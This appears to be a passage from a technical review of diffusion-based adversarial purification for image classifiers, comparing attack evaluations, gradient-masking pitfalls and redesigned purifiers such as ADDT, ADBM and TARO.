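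The special attacks, DiffAttack and DiffHammer, gave little benefit over the ordinary attack once they used the corrected gradients. Under the vote, DiffAttack left DiffPure at 39.5%, the same as the ordinary attack, and DiffHammer left it at 38.3%, a difference of three images. On GDMP, DiffAttack was slightly stronger than the ordinary attack, leaving the defence at 14.5%, but DiffHammer was weaker, leaving it at 25.4%.

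On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 classifier was 12.1% accurate under attack in the worst of eight runs and 29.7% accurate by majority vote. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.4% for the same classifier.

Voting over more purified copies made the defence more accurate. With 128 copies, DiffPure's accuracy rose to 47.7% and GDMP's to 32.8%, even though the attacker also averaged 128 runs for each gradient. Purifying one image 128 times in parallel took 26.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for ten copies. Kassis and colleagues report that further copies brought little improvement.

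These are the main published results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two use the larger classifier.

| Study | Gradient | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 42.8% |
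| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Vote of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Worst of ten | 17.2% |

The results with better gradients fall between 39% and 49%, apart from worst-of-ten. So DiffPure didn't collapse as PixelDefend did, and it still protects a classifier that would otherwise get almost every attacked image wrong. But it is well behind the best adversarially trained models, and a better attack could lower these figures again.

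### When worst-of-N is a fair test

Worst-of-N accuracy makes sense when an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and needs only one success, as when a spammer sends many copies of a message. DiffHammer considers login attempts, where the system might block the attacker after about ten failures. A purifier that is right 90% of the time offers little protection in such cases.

It is less suitable when the attacker gets only one attempt, or when the defender has enough compute to take a vote over repeated runs. It is also of little use for comparing how well two purifiers remove perturbations, because it penalises any randomness in the answers.

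The 17.2% figure comes from an especially severe test, because Kassis and colleagues score ten purifications at every step of the attack. A 100-step attack therefore gets up to 1,000 chances to make the classifier fail. An image with a 0.1% chance of failure on each try would survive 1,000 independent tries only 37% of the time. When they tested only the final image of a 20-step attack, with 20 purifications, the figure for DiffPure with the same classifier was 35.2%. The shorter attack may explain some of this difference.

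The comparison with unattacked images is also uneven. They report 89.1% clean accuracy from a single purification, but that figure would also fall if one error in ten runs, or in 1,000, counted as a failure. Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 runs raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3%, so chance errors are common enough to matter. A fair baseline would purify unattacked images as many times as attacked ones and apply the same rule for failure.

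A defender could also limit repeated attempts by deriving the random noise from the input with a secret function, so that the same image always gets the same answer. This would only partly solve the problem, because an attacker could get new noise by slightly changing one pixel.

### Purifiers that use the input only as a guide

MimicDiffusion, by Song, Lai and colleagues, starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input, and uses the input only to guide the denoising steps. In principle, this should make it harder for details of the attack to pass directly into the purified image. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack with a WideResNet-28-10.

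The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs to differentiate a gradient. Standard software disables this by default to save memory. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation therefore lost the only path from the input to the classifier's loss, which left its attack with almost no gradient to follow.

With the path restored, MimicDiffusion's worst-of-128 accuracy was 2.73%. Part of that fall comes from the change in scoring. Accuracy by vote, which is more comparable with the original result, was 25.8%, still 67 points lower. It was also below DiffPure's 47.7% by vote with 128 copies, although DiffPure's test used a larger classifier.

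*TARO* describes the same danger for purifiers that optimise the image, such as Score-Opt. Each purification step follows a gradient, and unless the evaluator sets the software to track how that gradient depends on the input, the attack treats it as a constant. The program still runs without an error and reports high robustness.

Exact gradients are still not standard. *NADD* uses Lee and Kim's surrogate, which it calls the most precise approximation. Kayhan and Yan used BPDA with EOT for their audio purifier because exact gradients required too much computation. Hoang and colleagues also used BPDA, and gave the attacker the random seed. Approximating the gradients can make a defence look more robust than it is. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy under BPDA but only 41.8% under PGD with exact gradients.

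Even an exact gradient does not guarantee a strong attack. Lin and colleagues used exact gradients against their shopping agent's purifiers and raised the perturbation budget to 128/255 as a check, but accuracy still did not fall below 30%.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that they say refutes the idea behind diffusion purification. According to the theorem, an adaptive attack optimises the entire denoising process and steers it toward an "adversarial distribution" of images by implicitly changing the diffusion network's parameters.

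The proof starts from the average probability of a wrong answer,

Q(x) = E[1 − M(f(x; ω))],

where M is the classifier's probability for the correct label and ω stands for all the random noise in the purifier. If everything is smooth, the gradient can move inside the average:

∇Q(x) = −E[∇ₓ M(f(x; ω))].

Averaging the gradients from enough random runs therefore gives the attacker the direction in which the chance of an error rises fastest. This is EOT with exact gradients. The result is correct, and it gives a reason to prefer the true gradient to a specially designed loss.

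The proof by Kassis and colleagues proves little beyond the fact that the purifier is differentiable. They write the diffusion network's parameters as if they depended on x, but the parameters stay fixed throughout the attack, and only the network's input and output change. The same proof would work for a random blur or any other smooth operation in front of a classifier.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can do any minimum amount of damage within a given budget. In the earlier two-point example, an attack moved +1 to 0.6. With noise of 0.2 and an exact score, the random purifier still returned +1 about 99.8% of the time. The theorem applies to that purifier, and the purifier's gradient correctly points toward −1, but an attacker with a budget of 0.4 will almost never succeed.

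The example also shows that two claims Kassis and colleagues combine are separate. Every image the purifier returns in the example is exactly +1 or −1, so even a successful attack leaves the output on the data manifold. The attacker can succeed by changing which realistic image the purifier returns. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that attacks exploit errors in the learned score or push images off the manifold. Both are plausible explanations of the experiments, but they need separate evidence. The case against DiffPure's original robustness figures rests on the measured accuracies.

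### Smooth changes and perceptual limits

DiffPure with voting kept some robustness at 8/255, so Kassis and colleagues looked for changes that the purifier's noise would not hide as easily. Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in different directions. The team's low-frequency attack instead passes the image through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker learns separate weights for every pixel, and also learns a direct change to the image, which the filters then smooth.

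This attack has no limit on the change to each colour value. It uses LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of an image network and intended to match human judgements of similarity. The attacker minimises

attack loss + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0),

where x′ is the altered image and c is a large constant. The penalty is zero while the distance stays below 0.05, and the attack discards any result above that limit.

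DiffPure kept at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 purifications, and GDMP kept at most 0.4%. On ImageNet, with eight purifications, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.4%. Voting had preserved 47.7% accuracy for DiffPure against norm-bounded attacks, but it gave almost no protection here.

The two figures don't measure robustness to the same threat. An even brightness shift of 16/255 exceeds an 8/255 limit, though a viewer might not notice it, while scattered changes of 8/255 stay within the limit but can be visible as grain. There is no fixed conversion between LPIPS and the largest change to a colour value, so the low-frequency results can't show that DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 is 3%. Athalye and colleagues make a similar point about attacks in general, that an attacker can disprove a claim of robustness only by staying within the limits the claim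 assumes.

The DiffPure paper presented purification as a defence against unseen threats as well as changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. It reported 55.0% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv with exact gradients could defeat all the purified systems they tried, although it visibly damaged larger photographs. Their results count directly against the claim about unseen threats, and a real attacker has no reason to respect a limit on each colour value.

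How much these results count depends on whether a threshold of 0.05 is strict enough. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold from earlier research and provide example images, but they did not ask people to compare the altered images with the originals. The attack is also too strong to help choose between defences. It reduced accuracy to 0.78% when Kassis and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

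## Experiments that isolate where the protection comes from

Under accurate attacks of up to 8/255, a classifier with DiffPure keeps roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, while the same classifier alone would have almost none. The purifier may shrink the attack until the classifier can tolerate it, or its random noise may stop the attacker from finding a change that works. Researchers have separated these two explanations by telling the attacker exactly which noise the purifier will use.

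### Revealing the noise

In a fixed-randomness test, the purifier still adds noise, but the attacker knows the noise values and the evaluators reuse them when they score the attack. The purifier then behaves like a deterministic network, so the attacker doesn't need to average gradients. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) applied a forerunner of this test to other randomised defences, computing attacks on copies with the randomness switched off or fixed.

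*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a DiffPure-style purifier built from DDPM, a standard diffusion model that adds fresh noise at every denoising step. The experiments attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images using exact gradients and perturbations of up to 8/255, and varied how much of the noise the attacker knew.

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
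|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward process only | 45.41% |
| Reverse process only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing the forward noise reduced the defence's performance by 2 points, revealing the reverse noise reduced it by 12, and revealing both reduced it by 30. Keeping either source of randomness hidden therefore preserves much of the protection.

A comparison with DDIM, which denoises without adding fresh noise, supports this reading. Both purifiers add the same kind of forward noise, but when that noise was revealed to the attacker, DDPM kept nearly all its robustness and DDIM lost almost all of it, because DDIM had no other randomness hidden from the attacker. If the forward noise protected the classifier by masking the attack, as the KL divergence theorem seems to suggest, revealing it should have affected both about equally.

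This follows from the formula for the forward process, which scales the image by √α and adds noise. If the clean and attacked images receive the same noise vector, it cancels out of their difference, which shrinks only from δ to √α · δ, or about 95% of its original size at DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting. Noise can hide the attack only from someone who doesn't know the noise vector, so any substantial shrinking has to happen during denoising.

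Liu and Wei, a separate team, ran similar tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images.

| Dataset and budget | One gradient per step | Averaged over 15 runs | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The paper emphasises the drop in accuracy from 71.9% to 23.7%, but the 71.9% comes from an attack that did not average its gradients. Compared with an attack that did, knowing the noise lowers accuracy by 36 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks also used BPDA, because exact gradients took too long to compute, so a better attack would probably lower the 29.5% accuracy further.

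When the attacker knows the noise, the two teams' accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 16.8% and 23.7%. These are low, but the undefended classifier's accuracy is zero, so denoising protects some images even without secrecy.

### Farther from the original

That protection does not come from restoring the original image. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 test, the attacked images started at an average l2 distance of 1.08 from the clean originals. Adding noise raised the distance to 9.0, and denoising reduced it only to 3.64, or to 2.81 with DDIM. On ImageNet, the distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7 by the end of the process. Structural similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796 on CIFAR-10.

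Purification also moves images farther from the originals when the added noise is small and random. Images with random noise of up to 8/255 ended 3.60 away, almost as far as the attacked ones. With four times as much noise, images started 4.0 away and ended 3.8 away, so purification begins to bring images closer only at about that distance. The forward noise erases fine detail and the diffusion model generates a replacement, which changes the image more than a small attack does.

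A large distance between two images may not matter to a classifier, since shifting a photograph by one pixel also produces a large distance. Liu and Wei therefore also checked whether purified images, taken as a set, resembled clean ones. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network computes from two sets of images. Purification reduced the FID, but a lower FID did not reliably mean better protection. For a purifier that denoises without first adding forward noise, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 150 worsened the FID from 0.150 to 0.201 but raised accuracy with known noise from 3.5% to 43.0%.

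### How much a purifier shrinks small changes

Liu and Wei found a better predictor by purifying many slightly altered copies of the same image. The copies started at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. After purification, their average distance from their new centre was 0.24 when every run used the same noise and 3.28 when each run used fresh noise. Purifying one unaltered image repeatedly with fresh noise gave nearly the same spread, so the noise affected the result far more than the small differences between the inputs did.

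With fixed noise, then, a purifier moves a whole neighbourhood of images to a new place and shrinks it on the way. The compression rate measures the shrinking:

CR = ‖f_ω(x₀ + η) − f_ω(x₀)‖ / ‖η‖.

Here f_ω is the purifier with its noise fixed at ω, x₀ is the clean image and η is a small random change. A rate of 1 means the change doesn't shrink, and a rate of 0.2 means it shrinks to a fifth of its original size. The formula measures distance from the purified clean image, f_ω(x₀), so the rate can be low even when both purified images are far from x₀.

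The table gives compression rates on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under a known-noise attack in brackets.

| Purifier | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552 (0.1%) | 0.299 (8.6%) | 0.231 (23.7%) | 0.201 (35.3%) |
| Denoising only | 0.461 (0.6%) | 0.248 (18.5%) | 0.195 (34.9%) | 0.177 (43.0%) |
| DDIM | 0.641 (0.1%) | 0.364 (2.2%) | 0.281 (10.9%) | 0.241 (15.6%) |

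Purifiers with similar compression rates have similar accuracy even if they work differently. DDPM with 150 steps and denoising alone with 100 steps both have rates of about 0.2 and accuracies of about 35%. Accuracy is close to zero at rates above 0.4 and rises steeply as the rate falls toward 0.2.

The steep rise reflects how much change the classifier itself can tolerate. At a rate of 0.231, an 8/255 attack reaches the classifier as a change of about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how large an attack the classifier could withstand on each purified clean image, and used this to predict the whole system's accuracy. They predicted 26.0% for DDPM with 100 steps (23.7% measured), 40.9% for denoising alone (34.9% measured) and 10.6% for DDIM (10.9% measured). This is strong evidence for the compression account, because the predictions did not require attacking the purifier.

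Two of the three predictions were too high, probably because the compression rate averages over random changes. Random changes point almost entirely off the manifold, where denoising shrinks them most, but an attacker can choose directions that shrink less. Liu and Wei followed a random change through the denoising steps. It shrank quickly at first, but the part that survived ran increasingly along the manifold, where it hardly shrank. For a DDPM purifier on ImageNet, their method predicts 42.2%, well above the 29.5% they measured with known noise for a similar system. This comparison is only approximate because the two systems had different clean accuracies.

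### Why averaged gradients miss the best direction

Compression explains the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise. To explain the additional protection when the noise is secret, Liu and Wei use a geometric model of the changes that fool a classifier. Let v be the direction in which the classifier fails soonest, as a vector of length 1, and let γ be the distance to the nearest error in that direction. The model assumes that only movement along v matters, so a change η causes an error if

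η · v > γ.

The changes of length ε that satisfy this condition form a spherical cap centred on the direction v, with its edge at an angle of arccos(γ/ε) from v. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, so it nearly always falls outside the cap.

If the errors form a cap, a classifier should fail suddenly when a random change, turned gradually toward the best attack, crosses the cap's edge. In a test on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell fairly suddenly, dropping from 75% to 25% over, on average, about a ninth of the mixing scale between the random change and the attack.

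The best direction for attacking a purifier is different for each set of noise values. Attacks computed for two different sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. An attack averaged over 15 runs had a similarity of 0.17 with the best attack for the noise used in scoring, so only 17% of its length lies along the best direction and counts toward γ. In this model, the averaged attack succeeds only on images that a perfectly aimed attack could break with about a sixth of the budget.

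More averaging can improve the aim, but only up to a point. Suppose that the best directions for any two sets of noise have the same cosine similarity c. The average of n such directions then has a similarity of

c / √(c + (1 − c)/n)

with the best direction for a new set. For c = 0.082, this is 0.22 with 15 runs and 0.27 with 128, and it can never exceed √c, or 0.29. The measured 0.17 is somewhat lower, but real attacks take many steps and don't simply average final directions. The limit fits a measurement by Liu and colleagues. As they averaged more runs, their attack came closer to the known-noise attack and accuracy fell, but both changes slowed down.

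The cap model is only a first approximation. When Liu and Wei mixed the known-noise attack with random directions, the mixtures did less damage than real attacks with the same cosine similarity. Real attacks must therefore also exploit curvature in the decision boundary, which the cap model treats as flat.

### Maps of what changes in the output

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examined single colour values instead of whole images. They changed every colour value in an image by 16/255, up or down at random, and repeated this with five patterns. They then purified each altered image and compared it with the purified original, averaging 10 runs for each. Their maps give every colour value in the output one of three labels:

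- **Purified:** the value never moves by more than 2/255.
- **Smooth:** it always moves by more than 2/255 and always in the same direction, although the input changed in both directions.
- **Sensitive:** it behaves in any other way.

The maps contained more smooth areas than purified areas. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often suppress or redirect it.

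This agrees with Liu and Wei's distances, but the maps are weaker evidence for random purifiers than for deterministic ones. Liu and Wei's ImageNet results suggest that a single run of a diffusion purifier can be off by roughly 10/255 per colour value, so an average of 10 runs could still be off by about 3/255, which is above the 2/255 threshold. The same purified original is also the baseline for all five patterns, so an error in it shifts all five responses in the same direction. Chance alone would give the five responses the same sign about a third of the time, and some of those cases would pass the threshold and count as smooth.

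Wang and colleagues also mapped the changes that purifiers make to unaltered images. Simple filters and JPEG compression left most of the structure in place, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. This helps explain why BPDA works badly on diffusion purifiers.

### Purifiers without random noise

Deterministic purifiers test more directly whether a generative model can protect a classifier without secret noise. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used neural networks for image compression, which store an image in a compact form and then reconstruct it. Some of these networks learn only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others also learn to make it look like a natural photograph, so they fill in plausible details, such as leaf texture, that the compression discarded.

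The table shows accuracy under adaptive attack on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Compression network | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |

HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior. The results for CRDR and MRIC are more informative because each has a setting that controls realism within one network. In every pair, the more realistic version protected the classifier better.

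Most of the attacks ran for only 10 steps, so longer ones might lower these figures considerably. But when the budget grew to 16/255, accuracy fell below 9% for every network, as it should if the attack works. Räber and colleagues also replaced the compressor's gradient with that of a network trained to imitate it, and concluded that poor gradients did not explain the protection. Realistic networks may also shrink small changes more strongly, in which case the compression rate could explain this result too.

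### Is protection from secret noise real?

Liu and Wei classify protection that disappears when the attacker knows the noise as gradient masking, meaning that the system is still vulnerable but the attacker fails to find the right change to the input. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness does improve robustness, even against an attacker who knows all the possible noise values.

Part of the disagreement is about what an attacker could achieve in principle. Let c(δ, ω) be 1 if the system classifies x + δ correctly with noise ω, and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible attacks reduce average accuracy on the image to

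A_secret = minimum over δ of E_ω[c(δ, ω)],

A_known = E_ω[minimum over δ of c(δ, ω)].

When the noise ω is secret, the attacker needs one change δ that works for as many values of ω as possible. An attacker who knows ω can choose a new δ for each value, so A_known can't be higher than A_secret.

Suppose a purifier uses one of two equally likely noise patterns, and a different change to the input defeats each pattern but no change defeats both. An attacker who knows the pattern always succeeds, while one who doesn't know it can succeed at most half the time, even with a perfect search. The remaining 50% accuracy, A_secret, is real protection as long as the pattern stays secret. Any measured accuracy above A_secret is due to a failure of the search. Liu and Wei's decomposition counts both the protection from secrecy and the search failure as masking.

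Nobody can calculate A_secret for a real purifier, but better attacks lower its upper limit. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much averaging and longer searches have lowered that limit.

| Attack | DiffPure | DDPM purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one run per gradient | 69.0% | 60.3% |
| 20 steps, average of 10 runs | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| 200 steps, average of 20 runs | 48.9% | 41.0% |
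| 20 steps, noise known | not reported | 16.8% |

When the noise was hidden from the attacker, better attacks removed 19 points of the DDPM purifier's apparent protection. The strongest of these attacks still fell 24 points short of the one with known noise, and that gap could be real protection, undiscovered attacks or both. *ADBM* (2024) also combined exact gradients with extensive averaging and left DiffPure at 45.83%, close to the 48.9% here.

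Liu and colleagues also corrected AutoAttack, which had counted a change to the input as successful if it caused a misclassification in a single run of the purifier. When they judged each change over 20 runs instead, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 62.11% to 56.25%.

When Liu and colleagues added an extra random step to DiffPure's denoising, accuracy under an attack that averages gradients over 10 runs rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.3%. The extra noise may have made changes that fool the model rarer, but it also makes an average of 10 gradients less accurate, and either effect could make the purifier look stronger.

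To show that the protection is real, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker a list of 128 possible sets of noise values. Changing the input based on the average gradient over all 128 sets raised the classifier's loss much less than a change aimed at a single known set. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for all noise. However, they tested only one-step attacks on 128 images, and a longer search might find a change that works for most of the sets.

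Transfer tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that many images can be altered by small changes that defeat a purifier across many noise values. They computed attacks of up to 4/255 through a simple three-step DDIM purifier, averaging each gradient over five runs, and then tried them on other purifiers. DiffPure failed on 63.6% of the attacked images, compared with 6.0% for attacks computed on the classifier alone. The attacker knew neither DiffPure's noise nor its exact design, so the attacks could not have been tailored to particular noise values.

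In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) reject randomness as a defence altogether. In their test, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with random noise and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between just two sets of noise raised accuracy from 67% to 83%. They conclude that denoising provides most of the protection.

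That conclusion conflicts with the later tests less than it seems to. Lucas and colleagues treated the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only source of randomness, although its denoising steps add noise too. Their test therefore resembles the one in which Liu and colleagues revealed only the forward noise, a change that barely affected the DDPM purifier. The attack by Lucas and colleagues also hardly worked on the random version, since the 88% is close to DiffPure's clean accuracy.

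There is better evidence about defences that average over many noisy copies of an input. For randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, fixed and fresh noise gave almost the same robustness once each prediction used about five copies. In either case, an attacker has to fool the classifier on several noisy copies at once. This could also explain why voting over more copies made DiffPure more robust. Differences between noise values can therefore protect a classifier even if the noise isn't secret, as long as the defender averages over enough of them, though each prediction then takes much more compute.

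A defender who purifies each input only once depends on keeping the noise secret. An attacker can try to learn the noise if it is fixed, or submit repeatedly if it is redrawn each time, since every submission is another chance to succeed. The defence also depends on the random number generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on randomized smoothing that changes only one in every 64 bits produced inside the generator, and argues that current standards don't protect machine-learning systems against such tampering.

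## Purifiers redesigned after the adaptive attacks

Nie and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy for DiffPure under attacks of up to 8/255, but later attacks using accurate gradients reduced this to between 40% and 50%. Designers have since changed almost every part of the method. Some train the diffusion model on attacks, while others replace the fixed denoising schedule with a search, add far more noise, or use the classifier to guide the result.

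### Training the purifier on attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model was trained only on Gaussian noise, which adversarial perturbations don't resemble. Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), by Liu and colleagues, trains the model further on noise that contains an adversarial perturbation. ADDT first freezes the diffusion model and a classifier, then adjusts a perturbation δ over five steps so that the classifier mislabels the denoised image. It then updates the diffusion model to recover the clean image despite δ.

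A raw attack would break the assumption that the noise is Gaussian, so ADDT reshapes δ first. It draws one Gaussian number for each colour value and replaces the largest entry of δ with the largest Gaussian number, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. For example, if the draws are 0.3, −1.1 and 0.8, the perturbation (5, −2, 1) becomes (0.8, −1.1, 0.3). The pattern of high and low values survives, but their sizes now look like ordinary noise. The network trains on

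x(t) = √α(t) · x₀ + √(1 − α(t)) · [√(1 − λ²) · ε + λ · ε_δ],

where ε_δ is the reshaped perturbation and λ sets its strength. At DiffPure's usual noise level for CIFAR-10, λ is about 0.09, so the attack supplies less than 1% of the noise's variance.

Liu and colleagues tested ADDT on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random runs per gradient. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8% and their DDPM purifier's from 41.0% to 46.2%. Extra training alone doesn't explain this. In a weaker test, the DDPM purifier reached 47.3% after further training on clean images, 47.0% after training with perturbations chosen without the classifier, and 51.5% after ADDT. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the purifier's random noise, so ADDT seems to make the purifier better at shrinking adversarial perturbations, in addition to any effect it has on the attacker's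 ability to target them.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. Under the corrected version of AutoAttack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 58.2%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under the 200-step attack rose from 35.3% to 35.8%, which could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets may need larger diffusion models and more training data.

The Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, which *ADBM* introduced, changes the path that the denoiser learns to follow. DiffPure treats a noisy attacked image as if it were a noisy clean one. ADBM instead trains the network to lead from the noisy attacked image to the clean original. Let σ(t) be the size of the noise relative to the image, T the time at which denoising starts and ε_a the attack. The training input at time t is then

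x(t) = √α(t) · [x₀ + σ(t) · ε + (σ(t)² / σ(T)²) · ε_a].

The whole attack is present at time T, a quarter of it remains when the noise has halved, and none remains at the end. This schedule also allows an ordinary diffusion sampler to run the process without access to ε_a, which a deployed purifier never has.

ADBM generates its training attacks with three steps of PGD, computed through the purifier and a frozen classifier. It holds the random noise fixed within each training step, so these attacks don't need averaged gradients. Removing either the classifier or the fixed noise lowered average accuracy under attack from 53.5% to about 50%.

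*ADBM* also proves that the distance between the purified and clean images goes to zero if the training loss does. This result has little bearing on real images, where even the best possible network has a positive loss because many clean images can produce the same noisy one.

The main tests used exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient on three samples of 512 CIFAR-10 images. The evaluators trained ADBM only on l-infinity attacks but also tested it on l1 and l2 attacks. The l1 budget limited the sum of all the changes to the image to 12, and the l2 budget was 1, twice the usual limit.

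| System | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l1, 12 | l2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Best adversarially trained network in the test | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |

ADBM gained about five points over DiffPure on l-infinity and l1 attacks, and less on l2 attacks. The adversarially trained network was 23 points better on l-infinity attacks, the kind it had trained on, and far worse on the others. All the adversarially trained networks had seen only l-infinity attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how a network trained on several kinds would have done.

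ADBM did much better when the attacker could only submit images and observe the results. Three such attacks left its accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76% to 82% for the strongest adversarially trained network. DiffPure also stayed above 90%, so this advantage doesn't come from ADBM's bridge. As with random text purifiers, some of the protection may come from misleading the attacker's search.

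### How much a trained purifier needs to know

DiffPure was attractive partly because it could be built without predicting the attack. ADDT and ADBM keep only part of this advantage. Both leave the deployed classifier unchanged, but training them requires choosing a classifier, an attack method and a perturbation size.

The purifiers do generalise beyond their training. ADBM's gain on l1 attacks, which were not used in its training, was nearly as large as its gain on l-infinity attacks. When ADBM was trained with one classifier and used with another, average accuracy under attack was 52.9%, compared with 53.1% when it was trained with the second classifier directly. With a vision transformer, a classifier of a very different design, accuracy was 43.2% after transfer and 45.1% after direct training, compared with 39.5% for DiffPure.

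ADDT's reshaping step keeps the defence general but gives up some accuracy against l-infinity attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained a DDIM purifier on ordinary l-infinity perturbations instead of reshaped ones, its accuracy on l-infinity attacks rose from 46.5% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on l2 attacks fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.3%.

The original claim therefore holds in a weaker but still useful form. The developers need examples of some attack, but these need not match the attack or the classifier that the purifier will eventually face. These tests all involved small changes to an image, so they provide little evidence about completely different kinds of attack.

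### Searching with more than one noise level

Score-Opt, described earlier, searches for an image that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged, and uses one random noise level at each step. Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization (TARO), published in May 2026, uses two or three. At each step it makes a slightly noisy copy of the current image and a noisier one, and denoises each copy in a single step. The result from the less noisy copy, u_fine, keeps the details and perhaps some of the attack. The other, u_coarse, is smoother and has lost more of both. TARO then moves the image toward the target

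u_coarse + γ · (u_fine − u_coarse).

The target is a blend of u_fine and u_coarse when γ is between 0 and 1, and just u_fine when γ is 1. The two-level version uses γ = 1.4 on CIFAR-10, which makes the target 1.4 · u_fine − 0.4 · u_coarse. This subtracts some of the coarse image, much as photo editors sharpen a picture by subtracting a blurred copy.

In *TARO*'s own tests, this combination of noise levels added little robustness against l-infinity attacks, although the paper credits it for the method's robustness. Accuracy under attack was 85.9% with γ = 1, which ignores the coarse image, and 87.0% with γ = 1.5, a difference smaller than the variation between trials. At γ = 3, accuracy fell to 55.8%. Score-Opt kept about 65% under the same kind of attack, so most of TARO's lead over it must come from something else, such as its noise schedule or its use of 20 purifications per prediction.

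An earlier method, AAOpt, changes the other half of the search. A purifier based on Bayes' rule needs a model of how the input differs from the clean image, and the usual choice is Gaussian noise. AAOpt trains a second generative model on real attacks and minimises

−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x_a),

where x_a is the input and p_pert is the learned density of the difference between the two. The search then favours a clean image x if removing x from the input leaves something that looks like an attack. TARO-AA combines this residual model with TARO's two noise levels. Like ADDT and ADBM, AAOpt and TARO-AA require their developers to generate attacks in advance.

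| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AAOpt | TARO | TARO-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255, approximate gradients | 85.1% | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| PGD, l2 size 0.5, approximate gradients | 86.4% | 69.2% | 88.2% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255, full gradients, 128 images | 85.5% | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, 64 images | 85.4% | not reported | 90.1% |

These figures are far higher than those for other purifiers, and several details suggest that the attacks were too weak. The PGD attacks in the first two rows averaged 20 random runs but took only 20 steps, and they used the gradient of a single search step to approximate the gradient through the whole search. TARO kept 88.3% under PGD and 88.9% under BPDA, while DiffPure kept 51.3% and 81.4%, so the better gradient seems to have added almost nothing to the attack on TARO.

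TARO's accuracy was also 19 points lower under the l2 attack than under the l-infinity attack, while every other purifier in the comparison was more accurate under the l2 attack. An l2 attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 2/255. The l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the same change, so the l-infinity attack probably missed many perturbations that would have worked. A penalty for disagreement between the denoised images raised TARO's l2 accuracy to 89.0%, but the evaluators measured this with the same approximate gradients.

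The attack with full gradients lowered TARO's accuracy to 71.1%, slightly below Score-Opt's 74.2%. The accuracy of AAOpt and TARO-AA hardly changed. Their residual model may really separate attacks from images, or it may produce gradients that AutoAttack can't use. AutoAttack is a poor test here because random variation interferes with it. In *ADBM*'s tests, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 62.7% even with exact gradients, while PGD reduced DiffPure to 42.2%. A similar drop would put TARO-AA at about 67%.

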